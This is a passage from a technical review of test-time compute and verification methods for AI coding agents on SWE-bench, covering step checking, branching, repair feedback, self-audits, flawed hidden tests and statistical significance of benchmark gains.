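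At a budget of 1.09 rollouts per task, though, choosing between finished rollouts adds little to the score. The extra 9% covers a second rollout on only 9% of the tasks. If the system picked those tasks at random, the score would rise by only 0.6 points, even with a perfect selector and even if the second rollout alone closed the whole 6.7-point gap between one rollout and the best of three. A few extra actions use much less compute than a second rollout, so they fit into almost any budget.

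### What the extra 9% leaves out

Zou and colleagues give a formula for the cost of checking actions:

cost ≈ (1 − z) × [x(1 + αc(n − 1)) + y(1 + c(n − 1)) + c(x + βy)] + cost of the gate

Here x and y are the input and output costs of an ordinary rollout, c is the share of steps where the system compares alternatives, and n is the number of candidate actions. The first term covers the history, which the agent rereads for each extra candidate at the cached price, a fraction α of the normal price. The second covers writing the candidates. The third covers the selector, whose output costs β times as much as the agent's. The share by which better actions shorten the rollout is z.

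With three candidates, total input that costs four times as much as total output, a cached price of 0.2 and a β of 2, a rollout with every step checked costs 2.9 times as much as an ordinary one. It would have to be 66% shorter to break even. If only 5% of steps are checked, the rollout costs 1.1 times as much and would have to be 9% shorter. When the agent's own model judged every step, rollouts became 17% shorter for MiniMax-M2.7 and 19% shorter for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, far less than the 66% needed.

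The 9% overhead leaves out the small verifier because Zou and colleagues ran it themselves and priced it at zero. But the verifier scores an action at every step, so it has to process about as much history as the agent does. If its input tokens cost a tenth as much as the agent's, reading alone would add about 8% to the cost of a rollout and nearly double the overhead. The method would still cost far less than three rollouts, which cost three times as much as one even if checking is free.

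The measured costs are also noisy. At the prices above, comparing three actions at 3.43% of steps should add only about 2% to the cost if the verifier is free. The rest of the measured 9% increase may come from chance differences between runs, or from checks late in a rollout, when the history is longest.

### Which steps are worth checking

Before training the small model, Zou and colleagues had MiniMax-M2.7 choose among five of its own proposed actions, but only in certain phases of the work. A separate model classified the phases.

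| Steps checked | Share of steps | Resolved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.5% | 1.00 |
| Every step | 100% | 76.0% | 2.32 |
| Every fifth step | 21% | 75.0% | 1.39 |
| While exploring the code | 41% | 76.0% | 1.68 |
| While fixing the bug | 9% | 76.2% | 1.35 |
| While validating the fix | 33% | 76.4% | 1.97 |
| While closing out the task | 4% | 76.6% | 1.29 |

Each row with checking comes from a single run, and the best and worst differ by only eight tasks, so the ranking means little. Checking 4% of steps did at least as well as checking all of them, for less than a quarter of the extra cost. Those steps come as the agent wraps up, so even this check during the work happens near the end.

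More checking can also lower the score. On the 202 tasks used for tuning, which have unusually variable outcomes, one trained version scored 72.28% when it compared alternatives at 0.47% of steps. When it did so at every step, it scored 67.16%, slightly below the 68.48% without a verifier. Zou and colleagues suggest that the verifier learned from actions that differed a lot, while three proposals from one model may differ so little that choosing between them is close to picking at random.

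In one test, telling MiniMax-M2.7 that a verifier would choose among its proposals and asking it to vary them also lowered its score to about 70%, a larger drop than the variation between runs would explain. The agent's work changed most in the early phase, when it normally moves from exploring the code to fixing it. A system that samples alternatives is therefore better off doing so without telling the agent or asking it for variety.

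### Branching where the agent is undecided

Mao, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *EGSS*, find the important steps in a different way. Their system measures how undecided the model is about which tool to use next, with the entropy of its probabilities:

H = −Σ P(a) log P(a)

where P(a) is the probability of choosing action a. If the model puts 98% on one tool and 2% on another, H is about 0.10. If it puts 50% on each, H is 0.69. Most steps have low entropy because they are routine, such as reading a file the agent has just found.

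At a step with high entropy, the system samples the next action four times. A judge with 8 billion parameters scores each continuation, mostly on whether the process makes sense. The system then keeps the partial rollouts with the highest values of

sum over steps of (log-probability of the action + λ × judge's score) / length^γ

where λ sets the judge's influence and γ adjusts for length. The surviving branches become four, six or eight candidate patches.

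EGSS also has a new selector for the finished patches. An agent collects the tests that all the rollouts ran while debugging and combines them with existing tests and new edge cases. The system discards patches that pass too few of these tests, and three models vote on the rest. Mao and colleagues tested the branching and the selector separately, which allows a direct comparison between checking during the work and checking at the end. These are the results with eight candidates on SWE-bench Verified:

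| How the system generates patches | How it chooses one | Kimi-K2 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent rollouts | Agent judges and a vote | 66.4% | 68.2% |
| Independent rollouts | Pooled tests and a vote | 67.6% | 70.4% |
| Branching at undecided steps | Agent judges and a vote | 70.0% | 71.0% |
| Branching at undecided steps | Pooled tests and a vote | 72.2% | 74.6% |

Branching alone added 3.6 points for Kimi-K2 and 2.8 for GLM-4.6, while the new selector alone added 1.2 and 2.2. Branching also raised coverage, which a selector cannot do, from 74.2% to 78.8% for Kimi-K2 and from 76.6% to 79.6% for GLM-4.6. The comparison is less certain with smaller pools because the paper reports both 68.4% and 70.6% for the full system with four Kimi-K2 candidates.

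Mao and colleagues report that EGSS uses 28% fewer tokens than earlier methods. The figure is an average over the three pool sizes. It compares branching with independent rollouts and excludes the tokens used for writing the pooled tests and voting. Some of the saving probably comes from shared steps, since branches that split at step 20 generate the first 20 steps only once.

Entropy measures how uncertain a model is, not whether it is wrong, so this gate misses confident mistakes. SWE-Verifier's gate could catch one because it scores the action itself, but only if the small model evaluates the action more accurately than the large one. Measuring entropy also requires the model's probabilities, which some providers don't release.

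### Sending the agent back to repair a patch

A verdict on a finished patch can be used to tell the agent that its work is wrong, as well as to accept or discard the patch. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, measured how much agents gain from this feedback. They built 280 chains of 20 coding requests each from the histories of 140 Python projects. The agent handles each request in a new conversation, working on the code that earlier requests left behind, and nobody tells it whether that code works. A chain counts as complete if the final code passes all the hidden tests.

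Ten models completed 51% of the chains on average. When the agent received a single message that verification had failed, and had one chance to repair each failed request, the average rose to 59%. Individual models gained between 1 and 22 points. The repairs took 47 to 294 extra model calls per chain, compared with 182 to 739 calls for an ordinary chain. They also added 3 to 9 points to the share of chains in which an agent broke a working test.

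Repairing mistakes early is especially valuable in a chain of requests because later work builds on the earlier code. The same request failed 9 to 19 percentage points more often on code with an undetected mistake than on the developers' own code. After a successful repair, the next request failed about as often as it did on code that had been correct from the start.

The message in this experiment came from the hidden tests, so it was always right and took no compute to produce. Agents can't replace it with their own judgment. The models were right 53% of the time when asked whether a finished implementation was correct. Seven of the ten accepted 77% to 95% of wrong implementations, and the other three rejected 41% to 58% of correct ones. If one of the seven lenient models did the checking, it would flag 5% to 23% of wrong implementations, and the agent would repair only some of those.

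False rejections matter less here than in selection, where they throw away a correct patch. Cuadron and Gupta sent false rejections to GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 at random on 100 chains. In about 98% of cases, the code still passed after the unnecessary repair, which typically took six to eight model calls. Rejecting one correct submission in ten lowered completion by at most two points. But the harm adds up over 20 requests. GPT-6 Astra completed 49% of these chains with no verdicts and 64% with perfect ones, but only 53% when half of its correct submissions were also rejected. The three strict models reject correct work at about that rate, so they would make poor supervisors too.

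A more informative verdict helps more than a repeated one. This table shows the share of failed requests that two models managed to repair:

| Feedback | GPT-5.6 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| "Verification failed", one repair | 30.0% | 29.5% |
| Names of the failing tests, one repair | 46.4% | 46.8% |
| "Verification failed", up to four repairs | 47.6% | 52.6% |
| "Verification failed", up to eight repairs | 53.9% | 58.7% |

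Naming the tests once helped about as much as three rounds of the bare message. Successful repairs typically took 17 to 19 calls, while runs that still failed after all eight rounds used more than 70, so a system should give up after a few rounds. Restarting the agent in a new conversation without any message didn't help, which suggests the gains came from the verdict rather than the extra attempt.

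### Agents that audit their own patches

If an agent can't judge its own work, asking it to look again should achieve little. Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, tested this with a demanding prompt. After submitting a patch, the agent had to assume it was wrong, work out the correct behavior again from the issue, run tests and try edge cases. It did this up to three times per patch. They compared the audit with several other ways of using extra steps, all with the same 30-billion-parameter model on SWE-bench Verified:

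| Method | Resolved | Agent steps, relative to one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 37.8% | 1.0 |
| Self-audit | 36.8% | 4.6 |
| Independent retries | 44.2% | 3.2 |
| Eight samples | 46.8% | 6.7 |
| Search guided by two-way tests | 52.8% | 3.2 |

The self-audit used 4.6 times as many steps and solved five fewer issues. Between 78% and 85% of the audits didn't change any code, and the agent almost never moved to a different part of the program. Sampling a new attempt from scratch solved 37 more issues than the audit and took fewer steps.

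Mao and colleagues saw the same weakness in ordinary rollouts. Kimi-K2 wrote and ran tests for its own patch on 440 of 500 tasks, and 157 of those patches (35.7%) were still wrong, barely below the model's overall failure rate of 36.8%.

The last row of the table shows that checking during the search can work if the evidence comes from running code. The agent writes a test that reproduces the bug, and the system runs it twice, once with the patch and once without it. If the test passes both times, it never triggered the bug, so the patch gets a score of zero and the system stops searching in that part of the code. If the test fails without the patch and passes with it, the score is at least 1.0 and the search ends. The result also determines where the agent looks next, unlike in a test-based selector.

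This search used about as many steps as the independent retries and solved 43 more issues. Without the run on the unpatched code, its score fell from 52.8% to 47.4%, so most of the advantage over sampling depends on that one extra run. Stopping early lowered the steps per solved issue from 728 to 503 without changing the score. The step count is only a rough measure of compute, because it leaves out how many tokens each step uses and how long the tests take to run.

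Mohsin and colleagues then trained the model to write better tests by adding small errors to its patches and rewarding tests that caught the broken versions. Before training, the typical test had no assertions (statements that compare a result with the expected one), so it could catch only crashes. After training, it had 11. On a fixed set of patches, the true-accept rate rose from 68% to 80% and the false-accept rate fell from 30% to 12.6%. For a generator with a solve rate of 0.3, that would raise the precision ceiling from 49% to 73%.

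Pairing the trained verifier with the original generator raised the resolution rate from 31.9% to 36.5% on 270 issues held out from training. Training also takes compute, but a developer does it only once, while extra samples take the same amount of compute again on every issue.

### Starting new attempts from old ones

A failed rollout usually contains something useful, such as a cause the agent has ruled out. *Scaling Test-Time Compute for Agentic Coding* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reuses this information. After each rollout, a model writes a short summary of what the agent tried, how far it got and what went wrong. The system compares the summaries in pairs, with eight votes per pair, and the winners advance until one is left. Summaries worked better than full rollouts in these comparisons because routine output in a full rollout obscures the important facts.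 The system then gives the best summaries to new rollouts, which can build on partial progress and avoid dead ends.

| Benchmark | Model | One rollout | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.9% | 77.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.0% | 77.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.9% | 59.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.0% | 65.0% |

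Most of the gain on SWE-bench Verified seems to come from selection. The tournament alone added 5 to 6 points, so the second round of rollouts seems to have added little. Those rollouts took fewer steps on average, but the full method still uses many times the compute of the single rollout in the table.

Reuse also depends on good checking. The number of chosen summaries that came from successful rollouts strongly predicted whether a new attempt would succeed. A verifier that picks a wrong rollout does more harm here than in ordinary selection, because the next attempts start from it.

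Working longer on the same attempt isn't always the best use of a large budget either. *Scaling Test-time Compute for LLM Agents* (2025) found that an agent revising its work in sequence needs to know when to revise. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compared one long session with several parallel ones on programming contest tasks and found that larger budgets favored more parallel sessions. Bug repair may differ, but in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, no repair round after the fourth fixed more than another 3% of the failures, so a fresh rollout may be a better use of compute by then.

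## How far can the benchmark gains be trusted?

A higher best@N on SWE-bench Verified means more of the selected patches passed the hidden tests. Developers wrote those tests to check their own fix, so they can miss a mistake that only an agent would make or reject a correct patch that works differently. Scores also vary by a point or two by chance, and the gap between many competing selectors is no larger than that.

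### Wrong patches that pass

In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) searched the leaderboard for wrong patches by writing extra tests. For each task, GPT-4o reads the issue, the official tests and a map of the repository's files. It picks the three files where new tests most likely belong, narrows these down to functions and then to lines, and writes 61 versions of the new tests. The system runs them on the developers' fix and on agents' patches that passed the official tests. Where the results differ, two of the researchers read the code and decide whether the official tests were too weak.

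One weak test came from seaborn, a plotting library. The task was to make a curve-fitting function handle missing data, and the official test used data with missing values in both x and y. One agent's patch removed missing values from x and y separately, then raised an error if the two no longer had the same length. It passed the official test but failed when only x had a missing value.

On SWE-bench Verified, Yu, Zhu and colleagues found weak tests in 26 of the 500 tasks. Of the 584 passing patches agents had submitted for those tasks, 92 were wrong. The benchmark's software also misread some test logs, for example when an entry ran over two lines, and fixing this exposed 79 wrong patches. Allowing for overlap, 169 patches lost their "solved" status, or 345 including SWE-bench Lite. Of the 45 entries on the Verified leaderboard, 11 changed rank. The leader, Amazon's Q Developer agent, fell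 from 55.0% to 53.6%, tying with devlo, which fell from 54.2%.

A later audit found far more. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, used GPT-5 to write tests for code that the fix affects and the existing tests don't run. The model then wrote wrong patches that passed the official tests, and added tests to catch the ones that still got through. The researchers applied both sets of extra tests to the 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 entries:

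| Extra tests | Tasks where a passing patch now fails | Passing patches rejected | Average fall in score | Entries that change rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTBoost | 10 | 105 (1.0%) | 0.7 points | 24 |
| SWE-ABS, leaving out 53 doubtful tasks | 206 | 1,683 (15.2%) | 11.2 points | 25 |
| SWE-ABS, all tasks | 251 | 2,184 (19.8%) | 14.6 points | 30 |

A manual check showed that the new tests for the 53 doubtful tasks depended on details of the developers' fix. Yu, Cao and colleagues revised or removed those tests before producing the last row, and they call 53 out of 500 a false-negative rate of 10.6%. Wu and colleagues point out that this figure is the share of tasks with a bad test, not the share of correct patches that the tests reject.

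Some of the remaining rejections are debatable too. In one Django task, 25 patches passed a database password to another program without converting it to text. SWE-ABS rejects them because they fail when the password is a number. But the issue, as Yu, Cao and colleagues summarize it, asks for a change in how Django starts the database client and doesn't mention numeric passwords.

Other estimates fall on both sides of 20%. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites an earlier study of three systems on SWE-bench Verified in which 7.8% of passing patches were wrong. *SWE-Proof* (2026) puts the share at 26.8%, but it counts a patch as wrong if a model can find any test that the patch fails and the developers' fix passes. That standard is probably too harsh when the issue doesn't specify the behavior. The share may also grow as generators improve, since wrong code from stronger generators passes tests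 more often.

### Correct patches that fail

OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. The reviewers found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%), so at least 16% of the benchmark's tasks are seriously flawed.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. For one issue in pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The issue never mentions that name, so a working fix that doesn't include a function with that name fails as soon as the tests load. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behavior that the issue didn't describe. One SymPy task describes a single bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.

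Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, extended the search for overly strict tests to all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They had two language models read each issue and its tests, and flagged a task when both judged that some reasonable fix would fail the tests. On tasks with known answers, this method caught 89% of the overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. It flagged 23% of the full benchmark. The top 30 entries solved 31% of the flagged tasks on average, compared with 88% of the rest.

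Aggarwal and Hu then had a model loosen the flagged tests and regraded 2,186 failed patches, of which 61% passed. If all of those patches were correct, each of the top 30 entries would gain 33 to 60 tasks, and 28 of them would change rank. Aggarwal and Hu treat this as an upper limit, because a looser test also lets wrong patches through. When they forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed. Most of the patches that passed came from five tasks, and in four of the five, the patches they inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one.

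When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with tasks in several languages. Five months later, OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026), after an audit estimated that about 30% of Pro's 731 public tasks were broken. Scores on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

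### What misgrading does to a contest between selectors

Suppose the hidden tests accept a correct patch with probability T and a wrong one with probability F, whichever selector chose it. If a selector picks a correct patch on a share s of tasks, its measured score is

F + (T − F) × s

A real gain therefore appears on the benchmark multiplied by T − F, so errors of this kind shrink gains but don't create them. The two audits of the top 30 entries give a rough idea of how small that factor could be. For a system that scores 75%, SWE-ABS implies that about 15 of the 75 points come from wrong patches, while Aggarwal and Hu's median of 45 extra tasks implies that correct patches worth 9 points fail. The system would then be right on 69% of tasks. The tests would pass 60 of every 69 correct patches (T = 0.87) and 15 of every 31 wrong ones (F = 0.48), so a real gain of 10 points would show up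 as about 4. Both audits probably overstate the errors, so the true factor is likely to be higher.

Errors that depend on the selector's choices are more serious because they can rank the worse selector higher. For example, if one selector scores 75% but a fifth of its passing patches are wrong, and another scores 74% with a tenth wrong, the first is right on 60% of tasks and the second on about 67%, ignoring correct patches that fail.

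Careful selection doesn't raise the benchmark score when the hidden tests miss a fault. A selector that tests the seaborn function with a gap in x alone can reject the faulty patch and submit a sound one, but both patches pass the hidden tests and score the same. If the sound patch instead fails an overly narrow test, submitting it loses the point.

A selector's benchmark score can also be inflated if it favors whatever the tests favor. Critics like the one for OpenHands learn from rollouts labeled by unit tests, so patches with mistakes that such tests usually miss tend to be labeled correct in their training data. Selectors that run the repository's existing tests have a more direct advantage, because the benchmark's pass-to-pass tests come largely from the same suite. Running existing tests is a fair way to avoid regressions, and a developer would do it too, but it means that some of the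 same tests are used both to select patches and to grade them.

Stricter tests can lower some systems' scores more than others', by enough to change their ranking. Under SWE-ABS, the top five entries, which had started within 2.4 points of one another, lost between 12.0 and 16.6 points. The leader, a TRAE system with test-time scaling, fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, while the runner-up fell from 77.4% to 65.4%. TRAE's larger loss may not be due to selection, since the two systems also use different models. A better test would take one pool of patches and grade each selector's choices three times, with the official tests, SWE-ABS's stricter ones and Aggarwal and Hu's looser ones. If one selector led under all three, its lead would be hard to attribute to misgrading.

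Coverage depends on the same tests, and therefore so does headroom recovered. Kozuchi, the agent that scores each patch on every run's tests, failed 92 tasks in all eight runs. Some of those tasks may have had a correct patch in the pool, given that Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the top 30 entries solved.

### How large a gain has to be

Even with perfect tests, 500 tasks give an imprecise score. For a system that solves a share p of n tasks, the standard error is

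√(p(1 − p) / n)

A score of 75% on 500 tasks has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 71% to 79%. Bahrami and colleagues report an interval of 70.8% to 78.4% for Kozuchi, which solved 374 tasks. The interval widens to 67.0–79.8% when they allow for tasks from the same project tending to succeed or fail together.

A comparison of two systems' separate scores is less precise than either score alone, because both scores are uncertain. When both are near 75%, the standard error of the difference is about 2.7 points, so a gain must be at least about 5.4 points to be significant at the usual 5% level.

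A paired comparison looks at the two systems task by task. If b tasks are solved only by the first system and c only by the second, the standard error of the gain is

√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

Tasks that both systems solve or both fail don't count toward b or c, so they add no noise. The table applies the formula to two selectors that score 77% and 75%, a difference of ten tasks. The difference is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors.

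| Comparison | Standard error | Gain in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 2.7 points | 0.7 |
| Paired, outcomes differ on 100 tasks | 2.0 points | 1.0 |
| Paired, outcomes differ on 50 tasks | 1.4 points | 1.4 |
| Paired, outcomes differ on 20 tasks | 0.9 points | 2.2 |

Two selectors that choose from the same pool tend to get different results on few tasks. They must get the same result whenever the candidates are all correct or all wrong, so their results can differ on only 174 tasks in Kozuchi's pool. Even on those tasks, two different choices may both be right. Kozuchi's selector chose a different patch from the fixed-order rule on 302 tasks and solved 14 more tasks overall. If the two scores were treated as independent, that gain would be only about one standard error. In a paired comparison, it is significant if the outcomes differ on 50 tasks or fewer, but that number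 can't be calculated from the totals alone.

The smaller a gain is, the more often two systems must get the same result on a task for the gain to be statistically significant. When Kwok and colleagues chose among patches from three models, they solved seven more tasks than Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the three, did alone. That gain would be significant only if their results differed from Claude's on no more than about a dozen tasks, which is unlikely because the other two models solved 38 tasks that Claude did not.

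Pairing results by task reduces noise less when the systems generate their own patches. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Sida Wang, 2025) compared pairs of models and agents on many benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified. The paired standard error of the difference was usually about the same as the standard error of a single score. For a score of 75% on SWE-bench Verified, that is 1.9 points, so a gain would need to be about 3.8 points, or two standard errors, to be distinguishable from noise.

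A shared pool also hides one source of chance, because the pool itself is a random draw. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran 12 agent configurations ten times each on SWE-bench Verified. Each configuration's best and worst runs were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. Setting the model to always choose its most likely next token didn't remove the variation. In one Django task, two such runs matched for 93 tokens, then one wrote that it would "search" for a class and the other that it would "check" the source code. The first run failed and the second succeeded.

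Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that with a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point gain takes about nine runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point gain takes 36. If scores after selection varied as much, nine runs with eight candidates each would take 72 rollouts per task. Testing both selectors on the same candidate pools would reduce the number of rollouts needed, and averaging over pools would reduce the noise further. In one of Wang's examples, a comparison of two training runs, averaging each task's result over five checkpoints raised a paired gain from 1.7 to 3.5 standard errors.

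Chance is unlikely to explain the largest gains, such as the 16.6 points between a single rollout and R2E-Gym's hybrid selector. But it could easily explain why extra test-writing runs beat extra patches by 0.9 points in the same project.

### Beyond twelve Python projects

Language models' training data includes some of SWE-bench Verified's answers, because the benchmark's projects are public and widely used. In its February audit, OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt three models about each task for up to 15 turns, and all three reproduced details of some fixes. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the fix, including the line numbers.

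Memory of this kind can help a verifier as well as a generator. The tests for one Django task require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't ask for. GPT-5.2 recalled in its reasoning that Django had introduced the parameter around version 4.1, and added it. A verifier with the same memory could pick the one patch that includes `edit_only` over equally good patches that don't. That memory would raise its benchmark score but wouldn't help it on private code. How much this has inflated selection results is unknown.

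The benchmark projects also have large test suites, which ordinary code may lack. On a project with few tests, a selector like R2E-Gym's hybrid would lose much of its advantage over a model-based verifier and depend more on tests it generated itself.

Pools like TestGRAD's are assembled from leaderboard entries, some of which already involved selecting among several rollouts. A pool of four patches may therefore have taken far more than four rollouts to produce, so gains on such pools are weak evidence of what one agent could achieve on a fixed budget.

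Newer benchmarks cover more languages, but their tests have similar faults. SWE-ABS's extra tests lowered scores by an average of 16.5 points on a sample of 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, slightly more than on SWE-bench Verified. To build their benchmark for generated tests, Lu and colleagues first screened the official tests with a language model and manual review. Only 461 of Pro's 731 tasks passed, compared with 278 of 300 in SWE-bench Multilingual and 110 of 113 in a newer set called DeepSWE. Their finding that generated tests often reject correct patches applies well beyond Python, though they measured the tests' verdicts and did not have a selector choose a final patch.

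Bahrami and colleagues tested Kozuchi on complete repairs in another language, running the same agent and selector on the Java tasks of Multi-SWE-bench. It solved 41 of 128 tasks (32%), compared with 75% on SWE-bench Verified. It ranked fourth of 42 systems and first among those using open models. The method evidently runs on Java projects without changes, but a ranking of whole systems doesn't separate the selector's contribution from the agent's.
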